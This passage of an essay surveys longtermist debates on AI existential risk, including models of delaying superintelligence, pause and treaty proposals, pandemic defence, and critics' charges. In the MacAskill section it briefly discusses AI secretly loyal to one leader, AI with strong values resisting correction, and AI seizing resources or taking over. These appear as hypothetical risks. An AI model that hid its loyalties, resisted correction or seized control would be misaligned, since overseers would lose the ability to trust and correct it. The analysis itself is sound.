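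He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI, which is 2% for Aaronson. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below half. Bostrom's model has a single launch, so anyone who uses it should count the total risk from the whole series of releases.

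Requiring consent doesn't settle when to build superintelligence, because a delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably object to a vote by healthy people to wait ten years. Häggström could answer that developers who build a lethal machine harm people themselves, whereas they don't cause cancer. Most moral traditions recognise that difference, but Bostrom leaves it out of his calculations. Public opinion seems closer to a slowdown than to either extreme. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that a September 2026 poll found Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, though Americans are about 4% of the people whose consent Häggström wants.

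### Jones's growth model

The economist Charles Jones approached the question through growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, with a 1% chance of human extinction in every year that people use it. A utilitarian planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. The planner should continue as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at about 6, so a year of growth is worth 10% of consumption and the risk costs 6%. As in Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so v rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

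How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally good. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years the planner runs the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
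| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists often use values between 1 and 3 for risk aversion, so reasonable people could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or refuse anything above a few per cent. Bostrom notes that Jones found a social planner would accept a much higher total risk if AI also made people live longer. People who already have plenty gain little from consuming more, but they may gain a great deal from living longer.

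The length of the future cancels out in Jones's simple model, because growth and extinction both last forever. This makes the model look neutral about future people, but it leaves out the option that matters most to longtermists, which is to pause, make the AI safer and start again. Jones's planner can only stop permanently, so stopping early means staying poorer forever, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* a delay means getting rich slightly later.

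### How fast does safety improve?

The results of Bostrom's model depend heavily on the rate of safety progress. Nobody has measured that rate, but two papers from autumn 2026 show what some forecasters expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes its main judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In its example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If developers first have to make a documented case that their systems are safe, the probability is 40%. The paper treats that requirement as a 12-month pause, so one year of work removes nearly half of the risk.

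*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is more optimistic about pausing. In its model, if takeoff would last 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if rivals race, 6.7% if both sides pause for two years and keep to the agreement, and 2.3% if they pause for three. Each year of pausing therefore cuts the risk by about 70%. If takeoff would last 36 months, the figures are 87%, 26% and 10%, a cut of roughly half each year. If the leader pauses alone in the 18-month case, it can wait only a year before its rival overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29%.

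If an 80% risk fell by 70% a year, Bostrom's formula would imply waiting about three years for the sake of existing people, or six for the sake of everyone. The choice of whose interests to count would then change the wait by three years, compared with two centuries when progress is slow. But the models' rates come from judgements about how useful a pause would be, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work.

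Slower progress in reducing risk could justify a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040. By Bostrom's formula, a 75% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 13 years, from 2026 to about 2039. Someone could therefore support nearly the whole delay without giving any weight to people not yet born.

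### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to go further and ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through an eventual transition to superintelligence.

Their case depends on both the risk and the rate of progress. If they are right that present methods would almost certainly lead to extinction, a few more months of testing would only reveal problems that nobody knows how to fix, and there would be no second attempt. If safety requires a science that doesn't exist yet, or smarter scientists than any alive now, people need decades, and governments have to stop companies from racing ahead in the meantime.

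On these assumptions, concern for existing people alone can justify a ban. With a 99% risk that never falls, launching gives them an average of 14 more years and not launching gives them 40, so never launching is best in Bostrom's model. With a 95% risk that never falls, launching gives them an average of 70 more years, so launching immediately is best. Nobody can distinguish a 95% risk from a 99% risk in advance, which is a good reason not to base decisions on the simple model when the risk is very high. The total view is less sensitive to this difference, since either risk makes it worth waiting a very long time for a safer method.

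Bostrom worries that a ban might never end. A treaty strict enough to work everywhere would leave nowhere for development to continue, and its enforcers might acquire dangerous powers. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI might also advance explosively once it ended. On the total view, permanently giving up superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe, if people need it to achieve most of the future's potential value. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, and that a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. The ban is then worth it if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16%, because 0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.8, the chance of avoiding extinction without a ban.

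Few longtermists defend "never" as a goal, though some of Bostrom's readers came close to doing so. One wanted humans to become wiser and more capable themselves instead of handing the world to superintelligent "aliens". This reader was willing to forgo superintelligence, perhaps forever, as long as people could reconsider the decision together. Someone who thinks such a future would be nearly as good as one with superintelligence has much less reason to fear a permanent ban.

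Many people inside the industry want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause to begin, so longtermists who prefer Bostrom's short, late pause and those who want to wait until 2040 could both sign the statement.

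Support for restricting AI development has also spread beyond campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Members of that majority may want very different things. Bostrom's pause of a few months and a delay of 14 years would both count as slowing down, while Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop.

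## What do they ask governments, companies and donors to do?

People who want AI to slow down often ask for very different policies. In late November 2026, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law to limit the pace of AI development, and announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. A day later, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project answered in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Both men fear losing control of AI, but Amodei thinks careful developers can make that risk very small, whereas Lifland thinks doing so will take many more years than America's lead over China allows.

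### Building AI at a safety-minded company

Amodei argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI. A company that builds it carefully can make its own models safer and put pressure on its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

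Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and because he expects AI to bring great benefits. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off its next main training run until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

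Lifland likes the waiting period but doubts that it would gain much time. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. These are uncertain outputs of a single model, but it is hard to see how such measures could add up to years. Amodei's strategy therefore works only if the remaining safety problems can be solved quickly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a good reason to doubt that they can.

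### A verified slowdown or halt

Lifland prefers the deal in "Plan A", a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this an arms control deal, because each country could take its time without fearing that the other would cut corners and race ahead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries would spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, and would keep the process reversible. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

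In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's staff have drafted a stricter treaty that might last for decades. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university departments as well as large companies. People could still use existing models.

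The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit on training. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years from now would achieve as much as one 243 times as large does today. Governments would look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers. The drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

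The treaty's drafters consider even a 10% chance of extinction enough to justify it, so supporters needn't share Yudkowsky's near certainty. But they do have to believe that safety may take decades and that governments can detect cheating. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters concede that the political will for a worldwide halt doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust. Amodei welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House has arranged with China, but that is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

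### Technical safety research

Both strategies depend on technical research, since a pause achieves little if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Some companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of this research, but MIRI's staff argue in their draft treaty that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

People outside the field have begun to join in. Jacob Tsimerman announced in summer 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, and he then founded the institute that Gowers advises. Gowers reports that even Tsimerman expects a treaty to do far more for safety than mathematics can, at least in the short term. Technical research can still be worthwhile, because a mathematician may have no way to bring about a treaty, but only if developers use the results and the research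 doesn't mainly help them build stronger systems sooner.

### If AI obeys its owners

If alignment research succeeds, AI will do what its owners want, even if they want to seize power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes AI systems that are loyal, perhaps secretly, to one leader instead of the law. A small group might also have sole access to the best AI for hacking or weapons design. He wants companies to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and to secure their systems so well that even senior executives have limited access. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it.

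MacAskill's other proposals assume that choices made in the next few decades could last a very long time. The first country or company to claim most of the Sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without a war, so he would delay such claims. He also suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, since hardly anyone would bother to oppose the clause now.

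MacAskill also wants developers to give AI good values as well as obedience. An AI adviser with good character could push back when a president asks for something selfish. If AI did take over, its values might determine whether people kept a flourishing society on Earth. But an AI with strong moral views may resist correction, and he expects companies to prefer predictable models that avoid controversy.

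MacAskill cares about AI rights because he expects almost all future beings to be digital, and he thinks companies will train AIs not to ask for rights. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports that he favours paying AIs for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. AIs would then have less reason to seize what they want, since they could earn it. But he warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make a takeover more likely.

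*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that nobody knows what the world will look like after such a transition, and that a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligence could have helped people write. MacAskill's partial answer is to give new laws and institutions an expiry date. For example, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. An expiry date keeps the question open, but it gives the decision to whoever is most powerful when the agreement runs out. MacAskill expects many of his suggestions to prove misguided, or even harmful.

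### Protection against engineered pandemics

The case for pandemic defence depends much less on forecasts about AI. Shulman and Thornley want the US government to pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. They also recommend a "Nucleic Acid Observatory", which would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens, at an estimated cost of $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. If these measures cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth

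0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year,

which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost. Nobody has to estimate the chance of extinction to accept this argument.

The longtermist case for preventing pandemics is less straightforward. MacAskill thinks another technological species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed everyone, which makes such a pandemic less important for the far future. But he also argues in Forethought's essay that a pandemic that killed billions without causing extinction could destroy democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative. Some longtermists still put extinction first. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, Tobias Häberli announced a biodefence fellowship at his organisation, Pivotal, that focuses more on extinction than most AI safety projects do.

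### Which belief leads to which policy

The table simplifies each position to the beliefs that do most of the work.

| What someone believes | What they would probably put first | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Making superintelligence safe may take decades, and governments can catch cheats | A verified worldwide halt | MIRI |
| It will take many years, and China might agree to wait | A pause now, followed by an agreed slowdown | Lifland |
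| Careful developers can make the risk small, and a pause would help authoritarian states | Building AI at a safety-minded company, under laws that limit its speed | Amodei |
| AI may well obey its owners, and choices made soon will last | Preventing seizures of power, and good rules for space, AI character and AI rights | MacAskill |
| Government policy should rest mainly on what benefits people alive now | Pandemic defences, safety research and whatever else passes a cost-benefit test | Shulman and Thornley |

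People can support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone who isn't worried about misalignment might support a halt to AI development because it would delay mass unemployment and AI-assisted coups.

### Where longtermists would put more resources

The February 2026 Summit survey asked its 59 respondents how much more or less of the field's resources each problem should get, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeovers by people using AI scored +0.78, and 43 respondents wanted to spend more or much more on preventing them. Making good futures better scored +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

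The question was about changes to present spending, and AI safety already gets far more than work against concentrated power, as MacAskill pointed out. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that respondents considered misaligned AI unimportant. One critic complained that prominent people had promoted human takeover as a priority in memos that attendees read before the meeting. The organisers replied that attendees had themselves upvoted many of those memos, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

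Respondents to the same survey could choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

MacAskill ran his own poll at the Summit and gave the results in the comments on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to imagine they could assign one highly capable person to any problem. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with how to govern the world after artificial general intelligence arrives. Engineered pandemics and other biological risks came fifth, followed by AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't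 communicate) and, last, space governance.

Only 16 people took part, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of Summit attendees. The poll's result on concentrated power matches the larger survey's, but this is weak confirmation because both drew on the same meeting. Space governance came last, even though MacAskill considers it enormously important. His respondents may have doubted that anyone can do much about it yet.

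### One project or many?

These policies conflict most seriously over how many organisations should build superintelligence. If a single project built it, there would be no race, and the project could slow down whenever it found a problem. But in Forethought's essay, MacAskill warns that whoever controls such a project might end up controlling the world.

Whether a single AI project is better than several rival ones depends partly on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. In an invented example, several rival projects would mean a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance of permanent dictatorship, while a single project would mean 10% and 20%. If a takeover destroys all the future's value and a dictatorship destroys a share L of it, the single project reduces the expected loss from takeover by 0.10 and increases the expected loss from dictatorship by 0.15 × L, so it is better only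 if L is below two-thirds. Someone who thinks that even a dictator would probably work out what is valuable should therefore favour the single project, while someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction should prefer to disperse power, even at a higher risk of takeover.

MacAskill looks for arrangements that avoid the choice, such as a coalition of democracies that share control, or a leading country with several competing companies. He also suggests that American allies build more data centres and chip factories so they have something to bargain with. This would spread power but also give a treaty's inspectors more sites to watch.

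MIRI's draft treaty creates a similar problem, because governments could abuse the powers it gives inspectors to track chips and researchers. MIRI answers that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and the treaty works, but weaker if the treaty fails, since governments might then have both the surveillance powers and the superintelligence.

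Longtermists also disagree about whether to publish research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make research ideas public so that outsiders could check whether AI is safe. In the discussion of the plan, one critic wanted to restrict publication because somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it and break the deal.

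### Racing China or agreeing with it

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without falling behind. But building up a lead looks just like racing, and may convince the other side that a deal is a trick.

MacAskill's essay suggests that the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its sovereignty in return for letting America go first. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected amount of pie is the same, so this argument relies on the last fifth being worth less than the rest. That is surely true for a government that wants its citizens to be safe and rich, but it may not be for someone who wants to fill as many galaxies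 as possible with happy people, since twice the resources might then be twice as good. But a race also makes an AI takeover more likely, which gives even that person a reason to prefer the deal.

He is fairly optimistic about cooperation, because leaders who are already powerful have little to gain from the upheaval of an economy that doubles every six months. Spying would also make it hard for either country to speed up unnoticed, so each could match the other's restraint step by step. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would take advantage of such a pause. Someone choosing between their positions has to judge how China would respond, and can't work that out from a moral theory.

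### Do these policies need longtermism?

Shulman and Thornley tested a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters with the methods that US agencies apply to road safety. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of nine billion, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, which is the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then apply the highest official discount rate, 7% a year for ten years:

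$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point of their argument. They defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That judgement may be right, but it is still a judgement. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which is only a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk per decade implied by their estimates, most of which come from Ord. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.05% per decade would reject the package, unless its effect on smaller disasters made up the difference.

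Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives saved by a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk supports the same case more simply, because it counts only people already alive. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, saving as many people with bednets would cost $32 billion. If mathematicians achieved only a thousandth of that cut, they would still save 8,000 expected lives, which would cost $32 million with bednets.

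These arguments don't cover everything that longtermists ask for. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most about $10 billion of their $400 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. They don't assess a worldwide halt to AI development, which would be a far greater sacrifice for living people if it delayed cures for their diseases. People with a high p(doom) can justify a long halt for their own sake, but those with a moderate p(doom) may need to count future generations to justify it.

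Longtermism would also justify refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest asking how much citizens would pay for them out of moral concern. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. The case for rules about distant galaxies depends even more clearly on longtermism, because almost nobody alive now would benefit from them.

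A strongly longtermist government would go further than cost-benefit analysis supports, cutting pensions and medical care to pay for small reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think voters would remove such a government, and that it would gain little because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test. Later measures also have less risk left to remove. If one programme halves a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, it removes half a percentage point, and a second programme that halves the remaining risk removes only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to stick to cost-benefit analysis in politics, while trying to persuade citizens to care more about the future.

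Ord disagrees that governments should ignore the larger stakes. He thinks many moral views, including ones based on what people owe to the past, imply that each generation should make an extra effort not to be the one that ends humanity.

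## How do critics characterise longtermists, and are they right?

Longtermists have become a political target because they ask so much of governments. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with a raised fist and the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) responds that people are judging the movement by its loudest minority. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the donations it directs have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone.

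Other critics make more detailed charges. Some of these fit particular longtermists well, but critics often apply them to everybody who worries about AI.

### One ideology with eugenic roots?

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan explains the less familiar terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, while extropians and cosmists want to settle space and become or create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people make better decisions and form true beliefs.

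Torres belonged to this movement from 2009 to 2019. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), they describe TESCREAL as the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley. Torres says its followers hope that humans will become or create "posthuman" species and fill the universe with trillions of digital people. They also say that every major company racing to build superintelligence grew out of the movement, and that the founders originally aimed to bring about this future, not to make a profit.

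Gebru and Torres also argue that the thinking behind the race is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, puts it. They say racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists are still widespread among people trying to build human-level AI. There is a real historical link, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares the eugenicists, who favoured certain groups within the human species, with people who now want to transform the species itself.

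This history is more relevant to transhumanism than to longtermism. The three premises of the case for longtermism don't involve improving people's genes, and Parfit developed his views on future people by thinking about energy policy and nuclear war. The origins of their ideas also can't show whether people at AI companies are prejudiced today, which requires evidence about the people themselves.

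In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), the second part of the series *Understanding the ASI Existential Risk Debate*, Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a utopia of digital posthumans. An "aligned" artificial superintelligence (ASI), which by definition avoids existential catastrophe, would therefore have to bring about that utopia, and Torres expects biological humans to die out in it. Under Bostrom's definition, never building such technology would also be an existential catastrophe.

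That last point is true of many longtermists, and even Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day. But humanity could avoid an AI takeover and still end up nowhere near utopia. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will fall far short of what it could be, and an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants is aligned in the usual sense.

The label "pro-extinctionist" also covers people with very different hopes. Torres (2026) concedes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in the movement reject replacement by AI and want posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings, such as people who have uploaded their own minds. Torres's label still applies to someone who would do anything to stop an AI takeover if they hope that everybody will eventually choose to upload. Torres has also argued that a peaceful extinction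 through falling birth rates wouldn't be bad in itself, though they don't want it to happen. Much of Torres's objection is therefore about what would replace humanity and how, which longtermists argue about too. Shulman and Bostrom had already raised the worry about utilitarians letting humanity perish before proposing their compromise.

Brennan accepts that the acronym TESCREAL can help outsiders see what people who disagree about AI have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice that both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds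 one of the seven views as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

According to DAIR's page, Torres considers the futures that effective altruists and accelerationists want "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant goal, but the two groups often ask governments for opposite things today. Merging them can cause confusion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), for example, presents Andreessen's case for speed as a longtermist obligation, although he appeals to deaths from car crashes and pandemics that AI could soon prevent. Bostrom's 2003 longtermist argument, by contrast, supports delay.

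### A distraction from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on extinction has made AI's real harms worse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries try to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes regulators designing rules for AI that doesn't exist yet, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

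Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the damage AI does now. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning companies and politicians towards future problems. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply and could also have caused the fear. More investment might even pay for work on present harms. The paper isn't neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but critics still have to show cause and effect.

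Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the news items about existential threats changed the ratings.

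| What people rated | Scale | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the June 2024 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

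If stories about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should show clear falls. Only one figure is negative, and that fall disappeared in a larger experiment. People in every group also still worried more about immediate harms, at least as measured by how likely they thought those harms were and how capable they thought AI was of causing them.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of saturation coverage like that of autumn 2026. People can also rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

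*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in US states with research on how people interact with computers. None of the committee reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals, compared with 48% of the research papers. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm came up in 13% of the committee reports and 57% of the papers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports. So existential risk had hardly distracted state legislators by summer 2026. The study doesn't cover Congress or the White House, and a topic's appearance in a report is only a rough guide to how seriously anyone takes it.

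Even if concern about extinction did take up some attention, that might be reasonable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to *Nature* with the ordinary risk-management principle that a large enough disaster deserves precautions even if it is unlikely. It also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

The charge of distraction fits charitable giving best, because a donor can't spend the same $100 on AI safety and bednets. Thorstad notes that doubts about AI risk would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Longtermists who fund AI safety instead have ranked malaria lower rather than forgotten about it. Critics who call this a distraction are saying that the ranking is wrong, and whether it is depends on the disputed probabilities and moral weights.

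### A story that serves the AI industry?

After Coxon left Anthropic, several writers argued that warnings of extinction help the companies whose staff make them. Serazio thinks the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). Richard Seymour argues that when insiders predict doom, they mean that their own work is "maximally important" and demands unprecedented investment (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026).

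In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the people who build AI know best, and rarely ask where their claims come from. He suggests that the people who build AI have come to believe the myth themselves, and doesn't accuse them of lying.

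Ball is right that knowing how to build an AI model doesn't make someone an authority on whether humanity will survive it, and estimates like Hubinger's have no solid data behind them. He is less convincing about where the warning came from. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's prophecies as earlier versions of it, but neither man had AI to sell, and the book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

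Critics also disagree about what drives the companies. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, says they are acting "outside market interest". He thinks they could stop work on the most dangerous kind of agent at almost no cost to their projected revenue, and guesses that they carry on because they hope to summon a "digital deity". Torres also thinks the race began for ideological reasons. If Newport and Torres are right, the warnings are probably sincere. But sincere warnings can still help sales, so Serazio could be right about their effect even if Seymour is wrong about what the speakers mean.

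In judging whether a warning about AI is marketing, the speaker's demands are better evidence than their tone. MIRI's draft treaty would end the business of building frontier models, so it is very unlikely to be an attempt to attract investors to AI. The charge fits Amodei better, since his company sells AI while warning about it and asks for rules that it expects to be able to follow. One reader of Newport's post suspected that the big companies want regulation to keep smaller rivals out. Another replied that entering the market already costs so much that regulation would add little. But Amodei has also delayed Anthropic's next model, which is hard to explain as marketing alone.

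Longtermists may also have a financial conflict of interest that Ball and Seymour don't discuss. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Connor Williams thinks the movement has already grown too close to AI companies to stop them. An organisation funded by donated Anthropic shares would lose money if governments halted AI development, which gives it a reason to prefer Amodei's policies to MIRI's. This conflict of interest would lead longtermists to play down the danger and ask for too little regulation, whereas some critics think the warnings are exaggerated for profit.

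### An undemocratic elite?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, made the democratic objection in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field was tied to a techno-utopian outlook that few people share, and that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide which risks humanity takes. They wanted researchers to consider other moral views and give the public more say. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a harsher version of the objection, that elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer AI's other harms, which will fall mainly on minorities.

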